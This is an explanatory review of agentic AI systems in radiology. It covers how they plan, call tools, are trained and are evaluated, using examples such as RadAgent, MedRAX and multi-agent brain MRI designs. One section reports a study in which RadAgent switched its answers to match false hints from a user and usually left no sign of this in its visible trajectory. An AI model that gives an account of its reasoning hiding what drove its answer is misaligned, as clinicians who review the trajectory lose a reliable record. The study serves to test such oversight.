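# Agentic AI in radiology: how systems that plan and act work, fail and are supervised

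## What radiologists do, and what makes an AI system an agent

Radiology is the branch of medicine that uses images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and ultrasound, to find disease, follow its course and guide some treatments. Radiologists are the doctors who interpret these images and write reports for the colleagues who requested the scans. In the past few years, developers have begun to build software for this work around large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They call the more independent of these systems agents. An agent is given a goal, such as a finished report on a scan, and chooses its own steps to reach it. It may look up earlier scans, run measuring software, draft text and, in some designs, book the patient's next appointment.

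### One chest CT, from order to follow-up

For example, a family doctor might want a 64-year-old former smoker to have a CT scan to screen for lung cancer. The doctor enters the order in the electronic health record (EHR), which holds the patient's notes, test results and earlier orders. The order then goes to the radiology information system (RIS), the department's software for orders, scheduling and reports, and a clerk schedules the scan. Many hospitals also run a hospital information system (HIS) for admissions and other patient administration.

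Before the patient arrives, a radiologist or a technologist (in Britain, a radiographer) picks the protocol, which specifies the part of the body to scan, how much radiation to use, and whether to inject a contrast dye into a vein. Lung screening usually uses a low dose of radiation and no dye. The technologist then positions the patient, runs the scanner and checks that the images are usable. The scanner sends the images, often several hundred cross-sections, to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores them and displays them on the radiologist's screen.

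The scan now joins a worklist, a queue of unread studies that the department sorts by urgency, waiting time and the specialist needed. When a radiologist opens the scan, PACS ideally shows any earlier scan beside it. If the earlier scan was made at another hospital, someone may first have to request it. This patient had a screening CT a year ago. The radiologist scrolls through the lungs, then the heart, the bones and the top of the abdomen, and finds a solid nodule 7 mm across in the right upper lobe. The same nodule measured 5 mm on the old scan.

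The comparison changes the patient's follow-up. Lung-RADS, the American College of Radiology's scoring scheme for lung screening, puts a solid 7 mm nodule on a first scan in category 3, and the usual next step is another CT in six months. A solid nodule under 8 mm that has grown by more than 1.5 mm within a year is in category 4A, and the next CT is in three months. Because volume scales with the cube of the diameter, a nodule that grows from 5 to 7 mm has (7/5)³, or about 2.7, times its original volume. If it grows at a steady rate over a year, its volume doubles roughly every 250 days.

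The radiologist dictates the findings and then the "impression", the short conclusion that most referring doctors read first, and signs the report in the RIS, which sends a copy to the EHR. In an emergency, the radiologist also makes a phone call. For a nodule, the slow part comes after the report, when somebody has to order the three-month scan, book it and make sure the patient turns up. Much of that depends on people outside radiology.

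Agents could take on work at almost any of these points. In *AI agents interact with radiologists, technologists and referring physicians* (2026), Luciano Prevedello, a radiologist and imaging informatics specialist, says hospitals are starting to introduce them in ordering, protocols, acquisition, worklists and reporting, though much of the work is at an early stage.

### Why radiology attracts this work

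The usual argument starts from workload. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* put the UK's shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and forecast 40% by 2030. It used September 2025 staffing returns from the clinical directors of all UK radiology departments. Complex imaging in England, mostly CT and MRI, rose by 9% in a year, while the UK's consultant workforce grew by 4.3%. In the US, the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute examined 2.9 million outpatient scans under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, and found that the time from scan to interpretation grew by 27% between 2023 and 2024 (Imaging Technology News, *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise*, 2026).

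Hospitals already have plenty of AI for reading images, but it has done little to reduce workload. Three-quarters of UK departments use AI of some kind. More than half use it to support interpretation, and nearly three-quarters of those told the College that it had no effect on their workload. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist and past president of the Radiological Society of North America, gives one reason in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026). He says detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check everything it marks to separate true findings from false ones.

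The College estimates that reading and reporting also take up only 48% of a consultant's time. Another 16% goes on meetings where specialists discuss patients' treatment, and 10% on advising referring doctors and vetting their requests. The College therefore sees more promise in tools for drafting reports and for administration, which few departments have. Both tasks are close to what agents are designed to do.

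It is mostly an argument from need, though. The directors gave their impressions of workload and did not time the work, and the College has a stake in the shortfall figure because it campaigns for more training posts. Langlotz's objection also applies, because a radiologist who has to check a drafted report line by line may lose the time the draft saved.

A second attraction is that nearly all the information in the nodule example is already stored digitally in systems that other software can query, using standard formats for images and clinical records. *Agentic Systems in Radiology* (Bluethgen, Van Veen and colleagues, 2025), a review of how such systems work, emphasizes this. Radiology combines many kinds of data with procedures that run across several computer systems, so a program that can only answer one question at a time is poorly suited to it.

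### Language models, tool calls and the F1 score

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to continue a text one fragment at a time. Given a list of findings, it can write an impression. A vision-language model also accepts images, so a user can show it a slice of the CT and ask what is there. Neither kind of model can look anything up on its own. Each has only its training and its input to work from, and it retains nothing between requests unless other software stores the conversation and feeds it back in.

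Tool calls get around this. The developer gives the model a list of programs with a description of each, and the model can respond with a structured request instead of an answer, such as a request to run the nodule-measuring program on a particular scan at a particular position. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as new input. Because the model never accesses the PACS directly, the software in between can also block a request. Bluethgen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ferber and colleagues in which GPT-4's accuracy on oncology cases rose from 30% without tools to 87% with them.

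Researchers often grade a drafted report with the F1 score, which combines two simpler measures. Suppose that an expert's report on a scan contains ten findings. A model's draft lists eight, and six of the eight are among the expert's ten. Precision is the share of the draft's findings that are right, 6/8 or 0.75. Recall is the share of the expert's findings that the draft caught, 6/10 or 0.60. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

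F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A draft with only one finding, which is correct, would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. The ordinary average would be a misleadingly high 0.55, while the F1 score would be 0.18.

The plain F1 score gives all findings the same weight, so a missed tumour lowers the score no more than a missed old rib fracture. Any F1 score also depends on what the researchers count (findings, disease labels or words) and what they accept as a match. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists an F1 of 0.772 for a language model that its developers trained specially to write impressions, but a 0.70 from a study that counted different units might be the better result.

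### A detector, a question-answering model and an agent on the same scan

A nodule detector takes the 64-year-old's CT and returns a mark on the image, perhaps with a diameter and a probability. Its developers fixed the input (one chest CT) and the output (marks) in advance. It processes every scan this way, whether or not anyone has a question about it, and the radiologist does the remaining work.

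A vision-language model is more flexible. A radiologist can ask whether the right upper lobe contains a nodule, get an answer such as "Yes, a solid nodule of about 7 mm," and then ask about the lymph nodes. But the user decides what to ask and what to show the model. If nobody supplies the old scan, the answer will not include whether the nodule has grown.

An agent starts from an instruction such as "prepare the report for this screening CT". A plausible run goes like this:

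1. The model requests the list of the patient's earlier chest scans from PACS and finds the one from last year.
2. It sends both scans to the measuring program, which returns 7 mm and 5 mm.
3. Because the nodule has grown, it retrieves the Lung-RADS rules for growing nodules and, from the EHR, the smoking history.
4. It fills in the department's report template, with category 4A in the impression, and files the draft in the RIS.
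5. It proposes a date three months away and waits for the radiologist to accept the report and the date.

If PACS had returned nothing at the first step, the agent might have searched a second archive, asked the radiologist, or written that no earlier scan was available.

The commentary *AI agents in radiology* (2025) uses a suspected stroke to draw the same contrast. A vision-language model describes one image. A language model with access to records helps draft a summary when a radiologist asks. An agent, given the goal of evaluating the patient for stroke, scores the first CT for early damage, locates the blocked vessel on a second scan, runs software that estimates how much brain tissue can still be saved, and flags the case as a candidate for clot removal. Yi and colleagues take an example from a trauma workflow that Faghani and colleagues designed, in which the agent finds a bleed in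 the brain, looks up the patient's clotting tests, identifies an abnormal value and includes it in the report with a recommendation for neurosurgery. Both examples illustrate designs rather than results from routine care.

The main difference between the agent and the other two systems is that the agent selects its own evidence. A detector's developers can run it on thousands of chest CTs and count the errors because they know exactly what input it will receive, whereas an agent's input depends on what it requests. In the example, if the agent's search misses last year's scan, every later step still looks correct. The agent measures the nodule accurately and correctly applies the rule for a 7 mm nodule on a first scan, but the patient comes back in six months when they should have come back in three.

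The steps in that case also depend on one another, and a supervisor may see few of them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, a primer for clinicians, estimates that a single output can involve anywhere from dozens to thousands of model calls, most of which the user never reads. Checking the final text for invented findings is a reasonable way to supervise a chatbot, but it would not reveal the missing scan.

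An agent can also take steps that change something, whereas a detector's mark or a chatbot's answer is only advice. Filing a draft alters a record, and booking a scan alters a patient's care. *Beyond Single Systems*, a paper on the ethics of such systems, describes a hypothetical agent for abdominal CT that recommends follow-up and arranges the procedures with the scheduling system. How much an agent may do without a person's consent is a separate design choice. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, insist that drafting an order for a clinician's approval and placing it are different levels of agency, even if the order's text is the same.

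### Where to draw the line around "agent"

Authors disagree about how much of this a system must do to count as an agent. Bluethgen and colleagues define an agent fairly inclusively, as a system that runs a language model in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing, with access to outside tools and some freedom to decide which actions to take, when and how. They use "agentic" even more broadly, for a spectrum that includes workflows.

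In a fixed workflow, a programmer sets the order of the model calls, and the model makes decisions only at set points, such as whether a scan goes to the software for CT or for MRI. In an agent, the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, until it reaches the goal, hits a serious error or uses up its budget. Real systems often mix the two. Bluethgen and colleagues advise developers to start with a single model call and add freedom only where a task needs it. They expect fixed workflows to suit many radiology tasks, where the steps are known and somebody will want to audit them. Their example of lung-screening reporting is closer to a fixed workflow than to an agent. A fixed workflow could also produce the run with the 7 mm nodule, as long as nothing unexpected happened.

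The same review sorts tools by what they do:

- **Fetching knowledge.** These tools bring in information that the model lacks, such as the patient's earlier reports or the current guideline on nodules.
- **Processing information.** Language models are unreliable at measurement, arithmetic and specialised image analysis, so they hand these jobs to segmentation programs and dose calculators.
- **Acting on the environment.** Such tools flag an urgent case, schedule an appointment or send a message.

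What a system's tools can do may matter more for patient safety than where the system falls on the spectrum from rigid workflow to free-ranging agent. A rigid workflow with a booking tool can send a patient to the wrong appointment, whereas a free-ranging agent with only look-up tools cannot, although its answer may still mislead its reader.

Baydili and colleagues are stricter. They look for planning, memory and adaptation, meaning that earlier results change later steps, and they state that using several agents, external tools or a multi-step pipeline does not by itself make a system agentic. The stroke commentary's definition is similar and includes planning, memory, tool use and feedback. *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology* (Salehi, Singh and colleagues, 2025) instead reserves "agentic AI" for systems in which several language-model agents cooperate, each with its own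 role.

These last two usages can classify the same system differently. The nodule agent, in which one model controls its own loop, fits Baydili and colleagues' usage if it revises its plan when PACS returns nothing, but it doesn't fit Salehi and colleagues' usage because it is a single agent. Salehi and colleagues' example has six agents: one searches the literature, one summarises, three propose answers, and the last picks the best answer or sends the process back to the start. The designer set the order in advance except for that last decision, so the system is mostly a fixed workflow.

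How much evidence there appears to be also depends on the definition of an agent. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, accepted any system with at least one of a short list of properties, such as calling tools as needed or keeping track of a task between steps, and included 223 studies from 1,106 records. Yi and colleagues describe a 2026 neuroradiology review that required autonomous observation, planning and action. Only nine of its 230 records qualified, and about 30% of the papers had used the label for conventional deep learning. The definition explains only part of the difference, because the searches differed and medicine is a far larger field than neuroradiology. *AI agents in clinical practice* instead defines agents by their effect, counting only systems whose steps changed the state of a clinical workflow or resource under human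 oversight. This would exclude an agent that investigates a case thoroughly but only gives an answer.

In June 2026 HOPPR, a company that employs one of the Bluethgen review's authors, began selling a tool called Presto Agent. According to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026), the tool takes findings from image-reading models that the radiology practice has selected and puts them into the radiologist's own template as a draft report. If these steps always run in the same order, Presto is a workflow rather than an agent. It might still count as "agentic" under the broadest definition, but Baydili and colleagues' definition would exclude it, and so would Salehi and colleagues' unless several language models share the work.

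If a hospital tested Presto and found that drafts saved two minutes per scan, a reviewer using the wide definition would count this as evidence that agents save time. But the test would not show how well a language model picks its own next step, because the practice chose the image-reading models and the program ran them in a fixed order. Likewise, a finding that agents often request the wrong earlier scan is no reason to distrust a product that never makes that choice. It is safer to reserve the word "agent" for systems in which the model repeatedly chooses what to do next, and to keep results from fixed workflows separate, even when the manufacturer calls its product an agent.

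## How a single agent plans, calls tools and writes a report

Nearly all single agents repeat the same loop of reasoning, acting and observing the result. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced this loop for language models, and developers still call it ReAct, a contraction of "reasoning" and "acting".

### The reason-act-observe loop

Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MedRAX*, published the loop of their chest X-ray agent as pseudocode. In words, it runs like this:

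1. The software assembles the state: the user's question, the images, the descriptions of the tools and a memory, which starts empty.
2. The model reads the state and writes out its reasoning about what to do next.
3. If it has enough for an answer, it gives the answer and the loop stops. If it needs something from the user, it asks and the loop also stops.
4. Otherwise the model picks a tool, and the software runs it.
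5. The software adds the reasoning, the tool's name and the result to the memory, updates the state and returns to step 2.
6. If a time limit passes first, the loop stops with a time-out response.

Yao and colleagues express the same idea in symbols. At step t, the model has a context c_t, made up of all earlier actions and results, and draws its next action a_t from a probability distribution π(a_t | c_t). Their innovation was to let a_t be a "thought", a piece of text that has no effect outside the model and returns no result. The thought is added to the context, so c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t), and later steps can use it.

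The time limit is needed because the agent can get stuck repeating itself. Yao and colleagues ran the loop on Google's PaLM model with a simple Wikipedia search tool and sorted a sample of its wrong answers by hand. Reasoning errors made up 47% of the sample, including frequent cases where the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful. None came from invented facts, which caused 56% of the failures when the same model reasoned without tools.

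The main alternative to the loop is a plan-and-execute design, in which the model writes the full list of steps and then works through it. A person can read the plan before any step runs, and the model doesn't have to reason after every result. But a plan made in advance can't depend on what the tools return. If the first step is to outline the fluid around a lung and the second is to measure it, the second makes no sense when the first finds no fluid. Bluethgen and colleagues recommend the loop for tasks whose steps can't be set in advance, and plan-and-execute for tasks that allow longer-range planning. Many agents combine the two, including the one that most of the rest of this section describes.

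### RadAgent, from first draft to final report

*RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes reports on chest CT scans. Its orchestrator is Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters. The model does not process the scan directly and works only from what its tools return.

Every run starts with a draft from CT-Chat, a vision-language model that writes a report from a whole CT volume in a single step. The agent then goes through a checklist with nine categories: airways; lung tissue; pleura (the lining around the lungs); heart; large vessels and the middle of the chest; diaphragm and upper abdomen; bones; chest wall, breasts and armpits; and devices such as catheters and pacemakers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the first version of the list, and a radiologist corrected it. The developers kept it short so that the agent could work out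 its own approach.

Ten tools are available:

- CT-Chat fills two of the places, one for drafting the report and one for answering questions about the whole scan.
- Gemma 3, a general vision-language model from Google, answers questions about single slices.
- A classifier called CT-CLIP gives probabilities for 18 common findings.
- Two segmentation tools outline structures on the scan. One handles organs, the other fluid around the lungs or heart.
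- Three tools pick out slices: the one where an outlined region is largest, several spread across the region, or several spread evenly through the scan.
- A windowing tool adjusts the contrast to suit lung, bone or soft tissue.

At each turn the model has to return a structured record with its next action and its current list of findings, which serves as running notes. The instructions tell the model to keep the list free of contradictions by calling more tools and going with the majority, and to base the final report only on the last version of the list. A finding that drops out of the list should therefore be missing from the report too.

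Suppose that a scan may show a pleural effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. A run could look like this (the values are invented, but the tools are RadAgent's):

| Action | Result | Running notes |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a report with CT-Chat | "Small pleural effusion on the right" | Small right effusion |
| Run the classifier | Pleural effusion: negative, probability 0.41 | Effusion uncertain |
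| Outline any fluid | Fluid beside the right lung, none around the heart | Right pleural effusion, no fluid around the heart |
| Select the slice with the most fluid | One cross-section | No change |
| Set the contrast for soft tissue | The same slice, easier to read | No change |
| Ask Gemma 3 about the slice | "Thin layer of fluid behind the right lung" | Small right pleural effusion |
| Finish | Report with a small right pleural effusion | |

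The agent calls the segmentation tool because the classifier disagrees. A fixed workflow could run all of these tools, but it would run them on every scan, even when there was no disagreement to resolve.

In practice, the trained agent is seldom this thorough. On the validation scans, it commonly obtains the draft, runs the classifier and then asks CT-Chat a series of questions. CT-Chat also wrote the draft, so it does most of the checking of its own work. The classifier is also less independent of CT-Chat than it appears, because the same research group built both and trained them on the same collection of scans.

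One of the trajectories that Roschewitz and colleagues published illustrates what can go wrong. CT-Chat's draft lists tiny lung nodules, the classifier returns "negative" for nodules with a probability of 0.43, and the final report keeps them. The report ends by stating that devices "like catheters, tubes, lines, pacemakers, or surgical clips were present", which repeats the checklist's wording as a finding, whereas a radiologist would name the device.

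In the other run, CT-Chat responds to a question about devices by asking for the scan. The agent then extracts five evenly spaced slices and gives them to Gemma 3, which describes several catheters, a surgical clip and a possible pacemaker lead that may need further imaging to confirm. The report includes all of these findings but omits the advice about further imaging. Roschewitz and colleagues present the run as an example of recovering from an error. The agent does recover well from the failed tool call, but this doesn't establish that the patient had any of the devices.

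### Training with GRPO

Most medical agents get their tool-use habits from a written prompt. RadAgent's orchestrator learned its habits through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same case. For each training scan the model produced eight complete trajectories, and each received a reward R. The "advantage" of trajectory i is its distance from the group's average:

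A_i = (R_i − mean of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Training then makes the choices in above-average trajectories more probable and those in below-average ones less probable. Comparing within a group matters because some scans are easy, and a trajectory that scores well on an easy scan earns credit only if it beats the average of the other seven. The method is crude because it gives every step in a good trajectory the same credit, including useless steps.

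Training ran for 150 steps with six scans per step and used 7,200 trajectories in all. It adjusted a small set of added weights rather than the whole model.

The reward has one part for the report and several for the use of tools. Report quality is the sum of two F1 scores:

R_quality = F1_18 + F1_abnormal

The first covers the 18 findings that the CT-CLIP classifier also looks for. For the second, a language model lists all the abnormal findings in the agent's final report and in the radiologist's report and matches them up, giving half credit when the finding is right but a detail such as its location is wrong. The tool terms are fractions:

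- Success is the share of tool calls that ran without an error.
- Diversity is the share of the ten tools that the agent used at least once.
- Coherence is the share of calls that produced either text for the report or something that a later call used.

A separate language model also judged, on scales from 1 to 5, how well the agent followed the checklist and how sensible its sequence of calls was. The developers divided both scores by five and added them to get R_judge. They used one formula for the first 90 steps and another afterwards:

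R_early = R_quality + 0.5 × diversity + 0.5 × coherence + 0.1 × success

R_late = R_quality + 0.2 × diversity + 0.2 × coherence + 0.1 × success + 0.2 × R_judge

Early in training, using eight tools instead of three raised the agent's reward by 0.25, as much as raising one of its F1 scores by 0.25. Under the later formula, the same change added only 0.10. The early bonus was meant to make the model explore, but evidently it didn't lead to lasting use of a wide range of tools, since the finished agent relies on few.

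None of the three fractions measures whether a call was a good idea. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in their review, *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, that a successful tool call doesn't show that the agent chose the right tool or interpreted its output correctly.

Roschewitz and colleagues also tried the two simpler schedules. When they left out the judge and used the early formula throughout, the agent stopped following the checklist and its calls became less coherent. When they used the late formula from the start, the agent followed the checklist but wrote worse reports, apparently because the judge penalised unusual sequences before the agent could learn which ones worked. The two-stage schedule did better overall, but the comparison doesn't isolate the judge's effect because the weights on diversity and coherence also differed between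 the runs.

### Results on CT-RATE and RadChestCT

The main test set comes from CT-RATE, a public collection of 25,692 chest CT scans from a single centre. For an outside test, the developers used 3,632 scans from RadChestCT, a collection from Duke University's health system. In both cases, a text classifier identified which of the 18 findings each generated report mentioned.

An F1 score for 18 findings can be computed in two ways. Macro-F1 is the average of the findings' separate scores, so a rare finding counts as much as a common one. Micro-F1 is a single score computed from all the decisions pooled together, so common findings affect it most. Suppose 100 patients have nodules, and a program finds 80 of them with 20 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.80. Another ten patients have fluid around the heart, and the program finds one of them with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.18. Across these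 two findings, macro-F1 is 0.49 and micro-F1 is 0.77.

On the CT-RATE test set, Roschewitz and colleagues report that RadAgent improved on CT-Chat's macro-F1 by 35.4% and on its micro-F1 by 18.6%. In absolute terms:

| CT-RATE test set | CT-Chat | RadAgent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 16.4% | 22.2% | 5.8 |
| Micro-F1 | 27.4% | 32.5% | 5.1 |

(The absolute scores follow from the published gains. The RadAgent project page still lists a first version's gains of 6.0 and 5.4 points.)

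The relative gain is large mainly because the starting score was low. If precision and recall were equal, a micro-F1 of 32.5% would mean that the agent missed about two-thirds of the findings in the radiologists' reports, and that about two-thirds of the findings it reported weren't in those reports. The improvement is still statistically significant and came mostly from findings that CT-Chat often missed, where a second look ought to help.

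RadAgent also beat CT-Chat significantly on RadChestCT, though the paper shows those scores only as a chart. An untrained version of RadAgent, with the same tools, prompt and checklist, already had a higher macro-F1 than CT-Chat, but its micro-F1 on RadChestCT was significantly lower than CT-Chat's until it was trained. So some of the gain came from the tools and the checklist, and learning how to use them added more, including on scans from a hospital that the agent hadn't trained on.

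*Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) reports much higher scores on the same CT-RATE test scans, with a macro-F1 of 53.5% and a micro-F1 of 59.6%. The agent starts from a report written for another patient whose scan looks similar. A small language model then chooses up to 24 questions about the current scan, an image model answers them, and a larger language model, Claude Opus 5.5, corrects the borrowed report sentence by sentence.

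Most of the lead over RadAgent comes from a better image model (see "How agents read images"), not from choosing better questions. Before the agent asked any questions, the borrowed report already scored 43.9% and 53.4% by a slightly different way of counting. That is about twice RadAgent's macro-F1.

### False hints and the limits of a visible trajectory

RadAgent's developers valued transparency as much as accuracy. A reader can check the trajectory to see which tool supported which finding. To test how far this record can be trusted, the developers borrowed an experiment from research on reasoning models. They picked one finding at random for each of 1,000 CT-RATE test scans and ran the system three times, once with the plain request, once with a correct hint and once with a false one. For a scan without calcified arteries, the false hint was "I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification."

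They calculated two numbers. Robustness is the share of originally correct answers that survive a false hint:

Robustness = (cases correct both without a hint and with the false hint) / (cases correct without a hint)

RadAgent scored 83.7% and CT-Chat 58.9%, but the two figures don't cover the same scans, since each system is judged only on the cases it first got right. Checking a suggestion against several tool results evidently makes the system harder to mislead. This could matter because real requests for scans often contain hints, such as "suspected pleural effusion".

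Faithfulness concerns the cases where a hint, true or false, did change the answer:

Faithfulness = (cases where the answer switched to match the hint and the system acknowledged the hint) / (all cases where the answer switched to match the hint)

Here RadAgent scored 37.0% and CT-Chat 0%. CT-Chat scored zero partly because it writes only a report, and reports don't normally include remarks about how somebody phrased the request. RadAgent can include such remarks in its reasoning. A language model was used to identify acknowledgements, and its labels matched a second model's 91% of the time on a sample of RadAgent's cases, so Roschewitz and colleagues treat 37.0% as an upper limit.

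In at least 63% of the cases where RadAgent's answer changed to match the hint, the hint doesn't appear in the trajectory. A reader would see a series of tool calls leading to a finding, with no sign that the user's remark had influenced the answer. Some of these changes may have been due to chance, since the orchestrator picks its words partly at random and two runs on the same scan can differ, but the trajectory doesn't record that either.

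The trajectory can't be a full account for more general reasons too. It reliably records events, such as the agent calling the classifier and the classifier returning 0.43. But the model generates the text of the reasoning between calls, and it can generate a plausible justification whatever actually drove the choice. Even an acknowledgement of the user's suggestion is weak evidence about causes. "The user suggests bronchiectasis, which is consistent with the findings" leaves open whether the model would have reported bronchiectasis (widened airways) without the suggestion. The trajectory also doesn't show what happens inside the tools. When CT-Chat answers that there is no effusion, the record contains the answer but not what in the scan produced it.

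The best way to find out whether something influenced the result is to change it and run the system again, as in this experiment. Whether clinicians can make good use of a trajectory is a separate question, covered in "What human review can and cannot catch".

### Prompted agents and stored experience

MedRAX, a chest X-ray agent, has no training of its own. Its original version used GPT-4o to coordinate the tools, relying on a prompt and the tools' descriptions. In a published example, a user asks it to mark the main disease on an X-ray. The classifier returns 95% for effusion and 86% for atelectasis (partly collapsed lung). The model selects effusion because its score is higher, and a second tool draws a box around it. When the user asks for the affected lung, the model infers from the box that the right lung is affected and calls the segmentation tool.

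Fallahpour and colleagues tested MedRAX on ChestAgentBench, their own set of 2,500 questions with six options each. GPT-4o wrote the questions from 675 published cases. MedRAX answered 63.1% correctly, against 56.4% for GPT-4o alone and 39.5% for CheXagent, a specialised X-ray model that MedRAX uses as a tool. On a second benchmark, MedRAX had the best overall score, 68.1%, but scored only 52.6% at telling similar findings apart. Guessing would give 50%, and CheXagent scored 59.0%. The developers also found that MedRAX sometimes struggled when its tools contradicted each other.

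MedRAX's developers concluded that breaking a problem into steps gives advantages "that scale alone cannot achieve". Results from November 2026 make that hard to defend. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *EATS*, reran MedRAX with newer models. GPT-5.5 scored 82.4% without any tools, far above the original agent, and adding the tools raised this by only 0.7 points. The cases are public, so some may have been in the newer models' training data, but the tools now add less either way.

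EATS itself adds a memory of past tool use. After each case, the orchestrator grades every tool call on five criteria:

- whether the output was relevant to the question
- whether it added information
- whether it helped to separate the possible diagnoses
- whether the reasoning used it properly
- whether it fitted the final answer

The system stores the average, which ranges from −1 to 1, in memory with the tool's name and the exact request. For a new question, it looks up to three very similar past questions and adds their records to the prompt. The model's weights never change. The loop ends when the model requests no more tools, or after seven steps.

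| Accuracy on ChestAgentBench | Model alone | With tools (MedRAX) | With tools and memory (EATS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.4% | 63.1% | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | not tested | 56.8% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 63.1% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.4% | 83.1% | 85.7% |

Memory produced small gains with all three models. With Qwen3-VL 32B, it also cut the time per case from 64 to 58 seconds because the agent made fewer low-value calls. Only a third of the questions had a past case similar enough to retrieve, which limited how much memory could help. When Li and colleagues split the questions into five parts and tested each part with a memory built from the other four, accuracy rose in three parts and fell in two.

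Grades based on the correct answers did no better than the model's own grades (65.1% against 65.2%), even though a tool that supported a wrong answer still gets a good grade from the model. Either the model grades its own calls well enough, or the exact grades don't matter much. The benchmark has nearly four questions per case, so some of the retrieved experience may concern the same patient. A memory built only from other datasets still added 0.7 points, which suggests that this overlap doesn't explain the whole gain.

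Neither MedRAX nor EATS ran on RadAgent's scans, so comparing their scores with RadAgent's can't show whether learned tool use beats prompted tool use. Wang and colleagues tested this more directly. They used GRPO to train models of four sizes to choose questions, and compared each with the same model working from a prompt alone, keeping the image model fixed. Training raised macro-F1 from 47.9% to 53.8% for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 54.8% to 55.4% for the largest, with 8 billion. These are single training runs, but the pattern fits an early result from Yao and colleagues, who found that a small model trained on 3,000 successful trajectories did better than a prompted model nearly eight times its size.

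Wang and colleagues also changed what the training rewards. They argued that a score for the whole report mixes up whether the agent found the right evidence with whether the writing conveyed it, so they reward individual questions instead. A question about whether a finding is present earns full credit if it corrects a mistake in the draft, and 30% if it targets a real mistake but the image model also gets the answer wrong. It loses credit if it replaces a correct statement with a wrong one, and rare findings count for more.

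Training an orchestrator therefore seems most worthwhile when the model has to be small, for instance so that a hospital can run it on its own computers. Training also makes the agent dependent on a particular set of tools. RadAgent learned to use ten tools, and Roschewitz and colleagues expect to need to retrain it if the set changes much. MedRAX can use a new tool as soon as a developer writes a description of it, although the model won't learn from the description in which cases the tool tends to be wrong.

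## Dividing the work among several agents

A single agent's input grows with every tool it has and every step it takes. Dividing the work keeps each input shorter. One agent can have the tools for preparing scans and another the tools for measuring tumours, each with its own instructions. But the agents then have to pass information to each other, and anything one leaves out is lost to the next.

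### Calling another agent or handing over to it

Suppose a user asks whether a brain tumour has grown since the last scan. If the agents work as tools, an orchestrator keeps the user's question and sends a segmentation agent only a short request to outline the tumour on both scans. It waits for a short response, then carries on. If one scan was blurred, the orchestrator won't receive that information unless the response has a place for it. In a handoff, the first agent passes control and the whole history of the task to the next agent. This loses less information, but the history grows, and the next agent also receives any earlier mistakes.

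Erdur, Scholz and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models for Training-Free Neuro-Radiological Image Analysis*, compared both arrangements with a single agent on brain MRI. The language models received only text and pointers to image files, so they relied on tools to process and analyse the images. The tools could remove the skull from an image, align scans with each other or with a standard atlas, outline tumours or 32 normal brain regions, and count, measure, locate and match lesions. The multi-agent designs split these tools among a preprocessing agent, a segmentation agent and an analysis agent. One design also put a planner with no tools above these three agents.

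There were three tasks. The first was to outline a tumour or brain region (43 queries), the second to measure lesions at one point in time (565 queries), and the third to compare scans from different dates (267 queries on 36 cases). With GPT-5.1, every design got the first task entirely right. On the second, handoffs scored 96.6%, the single agent 94.2%, agents as tools 92.9% and the planner design 81.6%. Erdur and colleagues ran the third task with three models:

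| Accuracy and cost per run, third task | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 94.4%, 5.0¢ | 90.3%, 9.5¢ | 92.1%, 17.7¢ |
| Handoffs | 92.1%, 4.3¢ | 91.4%, 8.5¢ | 93.3%, 15.2¢ |
| Agents as tools | 93.3%, 4.9¢ | 93.6%, 7.9¢ | 92.5%, 15.9¢ |
| Agents as tools, with planner | 91.8%, 5.1¢ | 83.5%, 13.0¢ | 82.0%, 16.9¢ |

The single agent and handoffs both averaged 92.3% accuracy. Handoffs cost 10–14% less, despite taking more actions, because each call included fewer tool descriptions. Erdur and colleagues conclude that handoffs consistently beat explicit messages between agents, but on this task agents as tools did better with two of the three models. In a revised version of the study, with 24 tools and newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6), the single agent again came close to handoffs, and agents as tools did worse. Differences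 this small probably depend on the model and the task as much as on the arrangement.

The result is clearer for the planner, which did worst with all three models and more often left out values that the user had asked for. In this design the analysis agent receives the planner's version of the user's request, whereas in the others it receives the user's own words.

Two failures in the study are more instructive than the averages. In one, an agent ran skull-stripping on a scan that didn't need it, which damaged the segmentation. The benchmark's public scans already have the skull removed, so a skull-stripping program may cut into the brain instead. The tool call still succeeds, so the next step receives no error. In the other, the result for a follow-up scan came back empty, and the agent took this as a complete response, meaning that the tumour had disappeared, although a failed segmentation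 can also return nothing. Splitting the work among agents wouldn't help here, since an analysis agent that receives only "tumour volume: 0" is even less likely to notice the problem.

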